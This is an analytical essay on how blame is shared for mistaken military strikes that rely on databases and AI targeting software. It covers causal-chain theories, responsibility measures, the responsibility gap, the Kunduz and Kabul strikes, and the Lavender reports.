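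An example that Blomberg uses for another purpose is closer to Knowing. Mouzone's bodyguard, Lamar, falls asleep at his post, and someone kills Mouzone. Blomberg imagines somebody telling Lamar, "Mouzone is dead, and it's your fault!" Although the killer acted freely and knew exactly what he was doing, most people would still blame Lamar for the death. This suggests that a careless person can still be to blame for a death when someone else killed deliberately.

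But Lamar's job was to stop killers, whereas the database staff's job was to stop officers from making mistakes, and the officer in Knowing makes no mistake about the house. On Du Bois-Pedain's reading, *R v Hughes* (2013) rests on a similar principle, that a person is causally responsible only if his conduct created the kind of risk that the rule he broke is meant to prevent. In that case, the UK Supreme Court quashed an uninsured driver's conviction for causing a death by driving. He had been driving safely when a man high on heroin swerved into his path and died.

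The shared view can therefore explain why the staff seem to get off lightly in Knowing. The deaths were not the kind of harm that made their neglect wrong, so the explanation doesn't require the officer's free choice to have absorbed their blame. We can test this with a case that has no such choice. Suppose the outdated entry causes an unarmed survey drone to be sent over the house, where its engine fails and it falls and kills the family. The staff still don't seem much to blame for the deaths, because people don't review old entries to protect houses from falling drones. So the mismatch of risks can reduce blame even when nobody has chosen to kill anyone.

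The two explanations lead to different conclusions about people whose job is more like Lamar's. Suppose a commander hears an officer boast of approving strikes on houses he knows to be occupied, but is too lazy to take him off the night shift. The officer then approves the strike on the family. If the officer's informed choice absorbs all the blame for the deaths, the commander is guilty only of poor supervision. That seems too lenient, since he failed to prevent exactly what he should have been guarding against. On the shared view, we can also blame the commander for the deaths.

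### Measuring responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, devised a measure that makes it easier to see how several people can each be fully responsible. Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter made the difference, but each would have done if five of the others had switched sides and made it 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern count the changes needed. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make a person's act decisive, that person's degree of responsibility is

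1 / (*k* + 1).

Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0. In the 11 to 0 vote, *k* is 5, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, each of the six winning voters is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1.

The scores add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like probability, even though each score lies between 0 and 1.

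In the story of the house, the family would have lived if the outdated record, the nomination or the approval had been missing. Each therefore scores 1, for a total of 3. The record's score does not depend on how much the officer knew.

Backups lower the scores in some cases but not in others. If two separate databases both listed the house, and either was enough to get it nominated, each record would score 1/2, because one record becomes decisive only if the other is changed. If two clerks were each supposed to review the same entry and neither did, each would score 1, because a review by either would have saved the family. So if an army responds to a bad strike by requiring a second signature, and the second signer also checks nothing, the first signer's responsibility is not halved.

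The measure described so far does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, explains that she and Halpern account for knowledge separately with a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what they believe. For example, if only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live round and nobody knows which, the marksman who has it bears a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

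Suppose the officer believes that one nomination in fifty is really a family home. His degree of blame for killing a family is then 1/50 in Misled and 1 in Knowing. In Careless he has the same beliefs as in Misled, so it is again 1/50, unless we use the beliefs he would have had after the ten-minute check. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so it doesn't settle whether an officer should answer for what he failed to find out.

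The staff might estimate a one in a thousand chance that any one unreviewed entry will lead to a strike that kills a family, which makes their blame for each entry tiny. But if they leave five thousand entries unreviewed, they should expect about five such strikes.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) points out that these measures leave out intention, the other actions open to a person, and how good or bad the possible results were. An analyst who listed the house out of hatred gets the same responsibility score as one who mistyped an address. The blameless analyst who made the original entry also scores 1. So does the family, because nobody would have died there if they had not moved in. Modellers can avoid some of these results by restricting which changes count, but they first have to decide what people ought to have done.

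The measure therefore can't prove that blame is not a fixed quantity, because someone who thought it was could divide every score by the total. But Chockler and Halpern do show that it is coherent to say three people are each fully responsible for the same deaths.

### A second wrong

Even people who accept all this may feel that the officer in Knowing is much worse than anyone earlier in the chain. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) offers an explanation that does not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

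A construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal finds them, takes it for a joyride and damages someone's property. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the property's owner, because she turns his carelessness into a contribution to the damage and leaves him owing compensation. If he remembered the keys and saw her on a security camera, whether his carelessness led to damage would be up to her. He can complain that she made him a contributor to the theft, but she has no similar complaint against him, because he didn't make her steal.

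In another version, the worker forgets the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer into the property. He is again responsible for the damage, but nobody has wronged him, because the wind can't wrong someone as a vandal can.

This keeps part of the old idea that the last person to choose has a special position, and it applies to a worker who was merely negligent, as the database staff were. Bazargan-Forward is writing about accountability, which he takes to mean that others may demand compensation from a person or harm him to prevent the damage. He leaves open whether the vandal's choice also makes the worker's conduct less bad.

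In Knowing, the officer similarly turns the staff's neglect into a contribution to a killing they would have abhorred. This gives the staff a real grievance, though a small one compared with the family's. The argument doesn't extend to Careless, because it applies only when a later person uses an earlier person's act for a wrongful purpose that the earlier person rejects. The careless officer was trying to destroy a command post, as the staff wanted.

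In Misled, the officer can say to the staff, with some justice, "You made me kill a family," because he would have rejected the nomination if they had done their work. The vandal could not say that the worker made her steal. So a person is not the worse offender just because he acted last in the chain. The officer was one of the victims of the staff's mistake in Misled, whereas he used it in Knowing.

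### Does distance reduce responsibility?

The philosopher Adam Hosein makes a weaker claim than Hart and Honoré. He thinks that other people's later choices reduce a person's responsibility for a harm but do not remove it. The reduction depends on how many people's choices come in between and how free those choices are. Hosein was writing about civilians who contribute to an unjust war. He wanted to explain why their victims may not kill them in self-defence, even if the victims may kill the soldiers.

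If he is right, the database staff keep only a little of the blame, because analysts, planners, a legal adviser and the officer all acted after them. Knowing and Careless would differ less than they do under the legal rule, because free choices come between the neglect and the deaths in both.

Helen Frowe, who also works on the ethics of war, replied with two examples. In the first, ten people stand in a line and pass logs to the person at the end, who throws them on a small fire in a house. All ten know that the owner is trapped inside and that a bigger fire will kill her. In the second, the same ten people stand in a circle and each throws logs on the fire. Hosein's view implies that the person furthest from the fire is the least responsible in the line, but that all ten are equally responsible in the circle. Frowe finds it incredible that their responsibility could depend on how they arranged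 themselves.

She thinks Hosein's view seems right only because people far back in a chain usually can't foresee what will happen. A shop assistant who sells a robber a gun knows less about the robbery than a friend who lends him one for it. But a longer chain does not always make harm less predictable. For example, a relay team of four is more likely to get a baton to the finish line than one exhausted runner.

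Everyone in Frowe's line knows about the trapped owner, so her example, like Stringer's conversation with Omar, doesn't settle the case of a careless contributor. But her explanation does apply to the database staff. They could not have predicted which house an officer would choose or when, but they knew that officers would use the entries to plan strikes, and that an unreviewed entry could therefore get someone killed. The number of people between the staff and the strike hardly affects that.

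Bazargan-Forward adds that an earlier act usually carries less risk than a later one, because its risk is the chance that the later act follows multiplied by the chance that the later act does harm. The commander who set up the targeting process is one exception. If his rules make it likely that officers will approve a few bad strikes out of several hundred, he risks more civilian lives than an officer who approves a single nomination.

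Moore's *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) gives a different reason to think that distance matters. In a passage that Simester quotes, Moore compares causation to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, which weaken as they spread until they disappear. Simester's own example is a ping-pong ball in a turbulent stream that later splits into two channels. The person who drops the ball in can choose where it starts, but after enough turbulence that choice no longer controls which channel it enters.

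Hart and Honoré worried that responsibility would run back without limit unless a free choice cut it off. The shared view can answer that causal influence runs out by itself, whether or not anyone makes a free choice along the way. Simester gives the example of a grandmother whose grandson becomes a killer. She gave birth to his father, but that is not a direct cause of the killing in any sense that matters to the law.

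The influence of the outdated record would not have faded at all if the software simply copied the record into the nomination. If the record was one of hundreds of inputs to a statistical ranking, and the house would probably have made the list without it, the case would be more like the ping-pong ball. An investigator would need to know how the software used the record to tell which of these happened in a real strike.

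### Kelly's agreement

In *The Dissipation of Liability*, Kelly defends the idea that the last person to act has a special status. His subject, like Hosein's, is who may be killed in self-defence. He starts from an objection by Frowe, in which a minister fraudulently mismanages the prison budget, knowing this will endanger the public, and a released criminal tries to kill someone. The criminal is the more immediate threat, but it seems wrong that he must bear all the risk of defensive force when the minister's fraud led to his release.

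Kelly answers that a society can agree who takes on this risk, much as it agrees what a banknote is worth or when to change the clocks. Soldiers put on a uniform and accept that the enemy may kill them, so that civilians don't have to take that risk. Once those soldiers are dead, the threat is gone, so there is no longer any reason to harm anyone in self-defence. Frowe had already rejected such an agreement because it would let wrongdoers decide among themselves whom their victim may fight back against.

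Whoever is right about self-defence, Kelly's argument doesn't support the view that the final approval absorbs the blame. He says that culpability, unlike liability to defensive force, is shared, comes in degrees, and remains after the threat is gone. The question of who was to blame for the strike on the house comes up after the missile has landed, when there is no threat left to defend against. Kelly does say at one point that soldiers agree to bear "a large measure of culpability" as well as liability, which is hard to square with the rest of his argument, but even this doesn't mean that they bear all of it.

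### Colleagues and strangers

In the classic examples, the people who break the causal chain are mostly strangers, like the man who pours petrol on someone else's dying fire. They exploit a situation that somebody else left behind, and nobody wanted them there.

The army keeps the database so that officers will act on its nominations. A commander gave the officer the authority to approve strikes, and a crew is waiting for his decision. Hart and Honoré themselves, in a sentence Williams quotes, listed authority beside threats and lies as a way one person can cause another to commit a crime. The philosopher David Rodin, whom Kelly quotes, thinks that defensive force should normally be aimed at the person closest to the harm. He makes an exception for war, where it may be used against anyone in the chain of command, because the members of an army share an intention in a way that strangers do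 not.

The staff and the officer had no shared plan to kill the family, so they do not count as acting in concert under the legal rule. But they did share an operation against the militia, and in Misled and Careless the officer's approval is part of that operation. The staff can't treat the approval as an outsider's interference, because they kept the records for that purpose.

In Knowing, the officer uses the operation for a purpose it was never meant to serve. He belongs to the same army as the staff, but he acts alone in killing the family. The condition that the parties act in concert therefore helps the staff's critics least in the one version where they need it. They must instead argue that blame is not a fixed quantity, and then show that the staff's neglect was serious enough, and the killing close enough to the harm they were supposed to prevent, for the staff to share the blame.

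The commander is harder to excuse than the database staff. Blomberg mentions two philosophers who accept responsibility for other people's free acts only under stricter conditions than his own. David Atenasio requires that the person held responsible authorised the other to act on her behalf, and Eric Wiland requires that the other took direction from her. A commander who delegates the power to approve strikes may meet both conditions for any approval that stays within his instructions. If he has let it be known that occupied houses are acceptable targets, the approval in Knowing stays within those instructions. The database staff authorised nobody and gave no directions, so they meet neither condition.

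A software supplier is outside the military, but it built its target ranking for officers to act on and may have adjusted the program to suit the way they work. If the company learns that the program keeps listing family homes and leaves the fault in the next version, it knowingly makes further deaths more likely. An officer who recognises one of those homes and approves the strike anyway deserves severe blame, but his approval does not change what the company knew when it released the software.

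## The view that no one may be blameworthy

A mistaken strike may be nobody's fault, although every view so far presupposes that somebody is to blame. Suppose the database staff had reviewed the entry for the house on schedule in March, when the militia was still there. The militia left in May, a family moved in, and the missile hit in August, a month before the next review. The officer made every check available to him, as in Misled, and the software ranked the entry as its designers intended. If six months was a sensible interval between reviews, the family died because of a false belief that nobody was at fault for holding.

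A similar conclusion can follow when people are at fault only in small ways. Suppose two clerks are reviewing forty thousand entries in order and have not yet reached the one for the house. Their supervisor asked for more staff, but a budget office with other urgent demands refused. An inquiry could criticise several of these people, but none of them did anything comparable to killing a family. If blame is not a fixed total to be divided, their small faults do not add up to a large one either.

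The officer's approval in the August strike shifted no blame from the staff to him, because they would have been equally blameless if a weapon had fired without his approval.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, as Champagne and Tonkens note. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict its behavior, so they lack the control over it that would make it fair to blame them.

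Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more the machine learns for itself, the more blaming the programmers resembles blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander who sent it accepted a risk, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, he did not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He wrote that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and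 why.

Sparrow thought that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem until combat became too fast for a person to do so. But he saw that a version of the problem remains whenever the person relies on information from a machine about the target. His example was a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. He asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong.

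No human chose to bomb the surrendering soldiers, but the officer did choose to strike the house. His excuse is ignorance, and an out-of-date index card could have given him the same excuse. Sparrow's reason for clearing the commander also mostly does not apply here. He accepted that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as he would be for artillery shells that land off target. A program that ranks buildings is at most unpredictable, so we can still ask whether the commander should have accepted the risk of bad nominations.

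Human approval may make responsibility harder to assign. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests that apportioning responsibility can be more difficult when a person and a machine make a decision jointly than when a person decides to deploy a fully autonomous weapon. The deployment is at least one clear decision to examine.

### What the war crime requires

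The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and he knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime.

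An officer who believes that a family's house is a command post does not intend to attack civilians, so he lacks the mental element of the crime. The international lawyer Heller (2023) writes that an honest mistake rules out the necessary state of mind even if the belief was grossly negligent. He gives the example of a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance that he believes is an enemy tank.

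The officers in Misled and Careless are therefore both innocent of this war crime, although only one of them did his job properly. It is harder to judge the officer who notices that the nomination gives no review date and decides not to look at the satellite image. He is reckless if he sees a real risk that the house is civilian. Heller notes that recklessness is sometimes enough for guilt under customary international law, the unwritten law that states accept as binding, but that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

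Command responsibility, under Article 28, does not fill this gap when the officer made an honest mistake. The standard is negligence, so a military commander can be guilty if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a subordinate must first have committed a crime, and an officer who made an honest mistake committed no war crime. The commander may still be to blame, because setting up a reckless process is no less blameworthy when the officer who used it was honest.

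National law can go further. The US military code punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and it treats killing someone through culpable negligence as manslaughter. An officer who is not guilty of a war crime could therefore still face a court-martial.

### Heller and Bo on honest mistakes

Critics of autonomous weapons often object that nobody could be convicted when such a weapon kills civilians by mistake. Heller replies that the same is true of human soldiers. A bombardier whose bombs drift into a town on an unexpected wind has committed no war crime, and neither has a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for fighters. He thinks the objection counts against autonomous weapons only if they would produce more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do.

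He also thinks that involving many people can make a conviction easier, because only one of them needs to have had the guilty knowledge. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for soldiers'. The officer who activated it may not have known this could happen, but a programmer who knew the weapon could not tell the uniforms apart might be guilty of aiding the crime.

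Blame depends on one person knowing enough. In the case of the house, one employee might know that many entries are old, another that the software ignores their age, and a third that officers rarely open the latest image. Each fact is fairly harmless by itself. Involving more people in a process increases the number who might know enough, but it can just as easily split the knowledge among them so that no one does.

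Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the gap already exists but denies that we must tolerate it. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because armies mostly combine people with software, including decision-support systems. People's assumptions shape the data and target profiles that the software uses, and its output then shapes what officers decide. She cites the idea of a *forced error*, a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. Counting only the officer's mistake or only the software's would misdescribe what went wrong.

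Bo cites the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone in an ordinary targeting process can feel innocent. The analyst who estimates casualties feels pressed by the commander to give an unrealistic figure. The commander thinks he relied on good information, and both can attribute the deaths to a gap in the intelligence. Bo fears that AI will add layers to this process. She expects the law on war crimes to put less weight on direct intent and more on known risks, and to punish failures to supervise as well as deliberate attacks. She warns that even then, some systems may be too opaque for a court to establish what caused the deaths.

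Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that whether decision-support systems help or hamper officers is an empirical question. If the systems' recommendations are accurate, an officer who distrusts them without good reason may be the greater danger. Heller did not address Bo's proposals about criminal responsibility.

Heller is right that honest mistakes excused soldiers long before anyone used AI. But a lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer deaths for which no one can be punished. A headquarters that approves twenty strikes a week, with one in twenty mistaken, carries out one mistaken strike a week. If software lets it approve two hundred a week, with one in fifty mistaken, it carries out four. Bo's changes might allow a court to convict a commander who knowingly ran such a process with poor supervision. They would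 not make anyone guilty over the August strike, because nobody there took an unreasonable risk.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in which no AI nominated the target show how a military has treated such mistakes. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It killed 14 staff, 24 patients and 4 caretakers, according to MSF's figures in Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016). The crew had meant to attack an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away.

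The military's final report blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures" (quoted in KUER 2016). General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, had described some of these in November 2015. The coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that roughly matched the description of the target. A minute before firing, they sent the building's location to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that it matched the hospital's location on a list of protected sites. A check that would have saved the patients was available, so the case resembles Careless more than Misled.

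Investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that nobody knew the building was a hospital. According to the summary quoted by Courthouse News, the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, but court-martialled none of them, according to RFE/RL. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch said the claim that war crimes require intent was "flatly wrong". He has some support in customary law if recklessness is enough, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that someone was aware of the risk.

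On 29 August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first said the strike had prevented an Islamic State attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later attributed the mistake to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. He found no violation of law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended punishing nobody, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed, according to a New York Times report quoted in *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023).

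| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 |
| Intended target | A site held by insurgents | A suspected Islamic State attacker |
| Official finding on the law | Some personnel broke the law of armed conflict, but committed no war crime | No violation |
| Discipline | Sixteen people | Nobody |
| Criminal trials | None | None |

These outcomes support Heller's claim that human mistakes already go without criminal punishment, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody was to blame. The Kunduz investigation found fault with sixteen people. In both cases the army was also judging its own members. Chomanski quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report describing a system in which commanders decided whether a case went to trial and had little reason to pursue one that might call their own judgement into question.

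Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes are honest mistakes that would excuse the people involved. They hold that people deserve blame when their conduct expresses disregard for those they harm, even if they did not realise they were doing harm. They also object to asking only what each individual knew. Many people contribute to a strike and each knows only a small part of what is happening, so this approach may excuse them all.

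Part of their evidence comes from the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that civilian deaths rose and fell as the United States changed its rules of engagement. If she is right, the people who wrote the rules had some control over how many civilians died. That is a good reason to examine their decisions, but it does not show that any particular death resulted from disregard for civilians, because even rules written with great care would not prevent every mistake.

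### Looking again for a blameworthy person

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that the gap exists. He argued that responsibility takes several forms, so when one is inappropriate, another may still apply. The officer in the August strike, for instance, can explain to the relatives why he approved it, even if he does not deserve punishment. Tigard's argument helps show that a blameless officer can still owe the relatives something. But giving an explanation is different from deserving blame, so if people find blame missing, Tigard mostly offers a substitute for it.

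Peter Königs (2022) asked why a responsibility gap would be a problem. When lightning kills a family, their relatives have nobody to blame, and blaming an innocent person would only add an injustice to their loss. Sparrow would answer that lightning has no reasons, whereas the relatives of people killed in a war are entitled to hear why somebody chose to attack. But the army could explain that to them without blaming the officer. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anybody responsible.

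If a process repeatedly kills families in this way, somebody is deciding to keep using it. We can therefore identify someone to blame more often with the reply that commanders are to blame for the process they set up than with the other replies. The commander does not need to foresee which house will be next. Heller similarly says that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using an autonomous weapon that he knew had acted unpredictably before. A commander who chose six-month reviews when the town was quiet may have been reasonable. After three strikes on newly occupied houses, he has to shorten the interval or warn his officers, and if he does neither, he is to blame for the fourth.

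This reply still fails for the first strike if the commander took proper care in designing the process. It can also fail in practice when he was careless. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* warns that opaque software could make it hard for investigators to tell a technical glitch from a systemic fault or deliberate misconduct, though digital logs might help them. A commander may be just as blameworthy when nobody can identify him as at fault, but to the relatives this will look the same as a case in which no one is to blame.

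### Putting something in place of blame

Other replies leave open who is to blame and propose another response to the deaths. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose, much as Champagne and Tonkens did, that people accept responsibility in advance for an autonomous system's unpredictable actions. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit" and restrict it to non-lethal weapons. Chomanski doubts that armed forces would enforce it, given how they handled cases like Kabul. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes imputing accountability when individuals can't be held to account in the usual ways, which would at least give the victims' relatives someone to demand an answer from.

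Dickinson, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, stresses that administrative accountability is important and overlooked. It can reach people who are never prosecuted, as it did when the army disciplined people over the Kunduz strike without prosecuting them. Some administrative measures, such as a letter of reprimand, assign blame for wrongdoing, but retraining an officer or moving him to another post doesn't necessarily do so.

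A state can also be made to pay, because under the existing law of state responsibility it owes reparation for violations by its armed forces, whether or not a court convicts anyone. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests that if armies ever field highly independent systems, it might be fairer to treat them much like organs of the state and attribute their conduct to it. But the state owes reparation only if the conduct attributed to it was a violation, and a mistaken strike that followed all the rules on precautions may not be one. The state might then owe nothing to the relatives of the family killed in August.

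Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) addresses that case by proposing that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even when the act that caused it was lawful. The relatives would not have to prove that the officer intended the deaths or that the database staff were negligent. This would also give the state a financial reason to review its records more often.

After Kunduz, the United States paid what it called condolence money, which was not reparation of this kind. Zabihullah Niazi, a nurse who had lost an eye and an arm, received $3,000. WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined in Mistaken Airstrikes on Afghan Hospital* (2016) reports that he called it "insulting". A larger payment that the state was legally bound to make might have seemed less insulting. But it would not have been an admission that anybody had done wrong, and some victims want such an admission more than money.

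State compensation does not clear anyone of blame either. If an inquiry into the August strike found that a supervisor had forged the March review, he would be to blame for the deaths even though the state had already compensated the relatives.

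## Whether the approver was informed

The approvals in Misled and Careless are uninformed under the legal rule because the officer does not know who is in the house. But he may still know how likely he is to be wrong. If he knows that one nomination in ten is mistaken and approves a hundred of them, he can hardly claim to be surprised when a family dies. A defender of absorption could say that he was informed about the risk and accepted it.

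### What an approver would need to know

The officer would need to know what the target is, in this case a militia's command post. He would also need to know the evidence for it, because an order intercepted from the building last night deserves more trust than an entry typed years ago. He should also know how often the system is wrong and what the nomination leaves out, such as a photograph of children's clothes on a washing line.

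An error rate is an average, so it can misstate the risk for a particular nomination. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 nominations rest on entries more than five years old, and that 80 of those are wrong, compared with 20 of the other 800. The overall rate is 10%, and the army teaches its officers that figure. But the house is on the list because of an old entry, so the rate that applies to it is 40%, and an officer who assumes 10% badly underestimates the risk.

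Omissions are harder to deal with, because the officer would have to know how the software or the analysts chose what to show him.

The approver could have all this information on his screen and still be unable to test the nomination. To test it, he needs a source that would probably give a different answer if the nomination were wrong. A recent satellite image is a good test because it would probably show signs of any family living in the house. A second database is no test if its staff copied the entry from the first. Wittgenstein compared this kind of checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. A confidence score is also no test if the software calculates it from the same data.

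Armies have not settled how much of this an approver must have. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet include a standard for commanders who approve AI-written recommendations. But an officer who had no way to test the recommendation is in the same position as the officer in Misled, however much information he had.

The defender's point about the gamble is a strong argument against the officer. If one nomination in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all of a hundred nominations are correct is about 1 in 38,000. An officer who approves all hundred is practically certain to kill someone by mistake, even though he sees only a 10% chance of error at any one house. He may deserve serious blame for that. But the argument does much less to clear anyone else, because the commander who told him to work with a 10% error rate knew the same figure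 and accepted the same deaths.

### A thousand nominations

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 buildings, of which 900 are military targets and 100 are family homes. An officer reviews them all. He wrongly rejects 5% of the military targets, which leaves 855 approved. The question is how many of the homes he correctly rejects.

If he catches 60% of them, he approves strikes on 40 homes. These make up 4.5% of the 895 strikes he approves, so his review has cut the error rate by more than half.

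If he catches only 5% of the homes, he rejects homes at the same rate as military targets. He approves 950 strikes, 95 of them on homes, so the error rate is 10%, the same as before his review. His approval adds no information, because a building he has approved is no more likely to be a military target than one he has not yet reviewed. He has prevented fifty strikes, but he could have done as well by choosing fifty at random. An inspector who saw the fifty rejections might take them as proof that the review works.

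The third possibility depends on why the nominations are wrong. Suppose 70 of the homes are on the list because of outdated records, and the other 30 because of unrelated faults, such as a misread signal. The officer checks each nomination against the same records that the software used. He is as careful as the officer who caught 60% of all the homes, and he catches 60% of the 30. But he catches none of the 70, because the outdated records match the nominations. He approves 82 homes in 937 strikes, an error rate of 8.8%.

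| What the officer catches | Homes approved | Total strikes | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of all the homes | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 5% of all the homes | 95 | 950 | 10% |
| 60% of the 30 unrelated errors, none of the 70 from stale records | 82 | 937 | 8.8% |
| All of the 30 unrelated errors, none of the 70 from stale records | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |

The last row shows the best result that even a flawless officer could achieve with the shared records. An officer with his own recent images would match it even if he were so careless that he caught only 30% of all the homes. So the independence of an officer's evidence matters as well as his care.

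A second approval also helps much more when the officers have independent evidence. Suppose another officer reviews whatever the first one approved, rejects another 5% of the military targets and catches 60% of the remaining errors he can detect. The share of mistaken strikes falls from 4.5% to 1.9% if both officers have independent evidence, but only from 8.8% to 8.4% if both rely on the stale records.

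These figures are invented, and real evidence is rarely wholly independent or wholly shared. A satellite image taken before the militia left, for instance, would repeat the database's mistake. But the example shows why an inquiry that covers only whether the officer was careful may miss the main fault. For the seventy families whose homes were listed because of stale records, he was in the same position as the officer in Misled, and whoever decided that he would check nominations against the database put him in that position.

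### Douer and Meyer's measure

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to calculate how much of a joint decision comes from the human. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, started from the problem of a person who gets all his information through a machine and has no independent source. They used information theory, which expresses uncertainty as a number. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a decision that is certain in advance has an uncertainty of 0. Their measure is

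H(X | Y) / H(X),

where X is the human's decision and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision before we know the output, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left once we know it. The result is 1 if the output tells us nothing about what the human will do, and 0 if it tells us everything.

Suppose the software flags half of the buildings it examines as targets, and the officer agrees with it 95% of the time, whether or not it has flagged the building. He strikes half the buildings overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the software's output, there is only a 5% chance that he will depart from it, and the remaining uncertainty is

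−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

His share of the responsibility is therefore about 0.29. With 99% agreement it would be about 0.08. The calculation has to include buildings the software did not flag, because Y is the same for every flagged building. If it covered only flagged buildings, knowing Y would remove no uncertainty, and almost any officer's share would be 1.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system in which a machine classifies objects and a human, who may overrule it, decides whether to fire. They proved that the human's share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects, and rises as the human gets better at it. In their numerical example, the human's share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as he is, and close to zero when it is three times as good. The share is higher if the human weighs mistakes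 very differently from the way the machine is set to, for instance because he is far more worried about hitting civilians, since he then has a reason to overrule even an accurate machine.

These results assume that the human and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. They also assume that the human is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. The first assumption is false for an officer who checks nominations against the software's own records. He would probably agree with the software more often than the model predicts, and so have a smaller share.

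Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments where participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the share of responsibility that participants actually took on and how responsible they felt. People seem to notice when they are contributing little, at least in a laboratory, but the experiments did not test whether officers notice it during a war.

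The formula measures how independent an officer's decisions are of the software, which doesn't show whether the officer was well informed. If the software is always right, an officer who investigates every building thoroughly will always agree with it and score 0, the same as an officer who approves everything it flags without reading it. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores a perfect 1, although his decisions have nothing to do with who is in the building.

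Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they set out to measure causal contribution, not diligence. If the software is that good, the careful officer's work does change very little. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) later developed separate measures for past events, one for what the human added to the information behind a decision and another for how reasonable his action was. A careful approver of an excellent system could score low on the first and high on the second.

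We therefore need to know why an officer's score is low before we can excuse him. An officer who never opens the satellite images will follow the software almost every time, and his small share of the decision is his own fault. Another officer with the same score may have had no images to open. A low score on Douer and Meyer's original measure is also compatible with the approval's full score on Chockler and Halpern's, because the original measure is an average over many decisions, while Chockler and Halpern's applies to a single event.

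### The Lavender reports

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described officers who had almost no way to check the targets they approved. Their investigation, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. These sources said a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army had trained it on data about known members, and it rated other people by how closely they resembled those members. At its peak, it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

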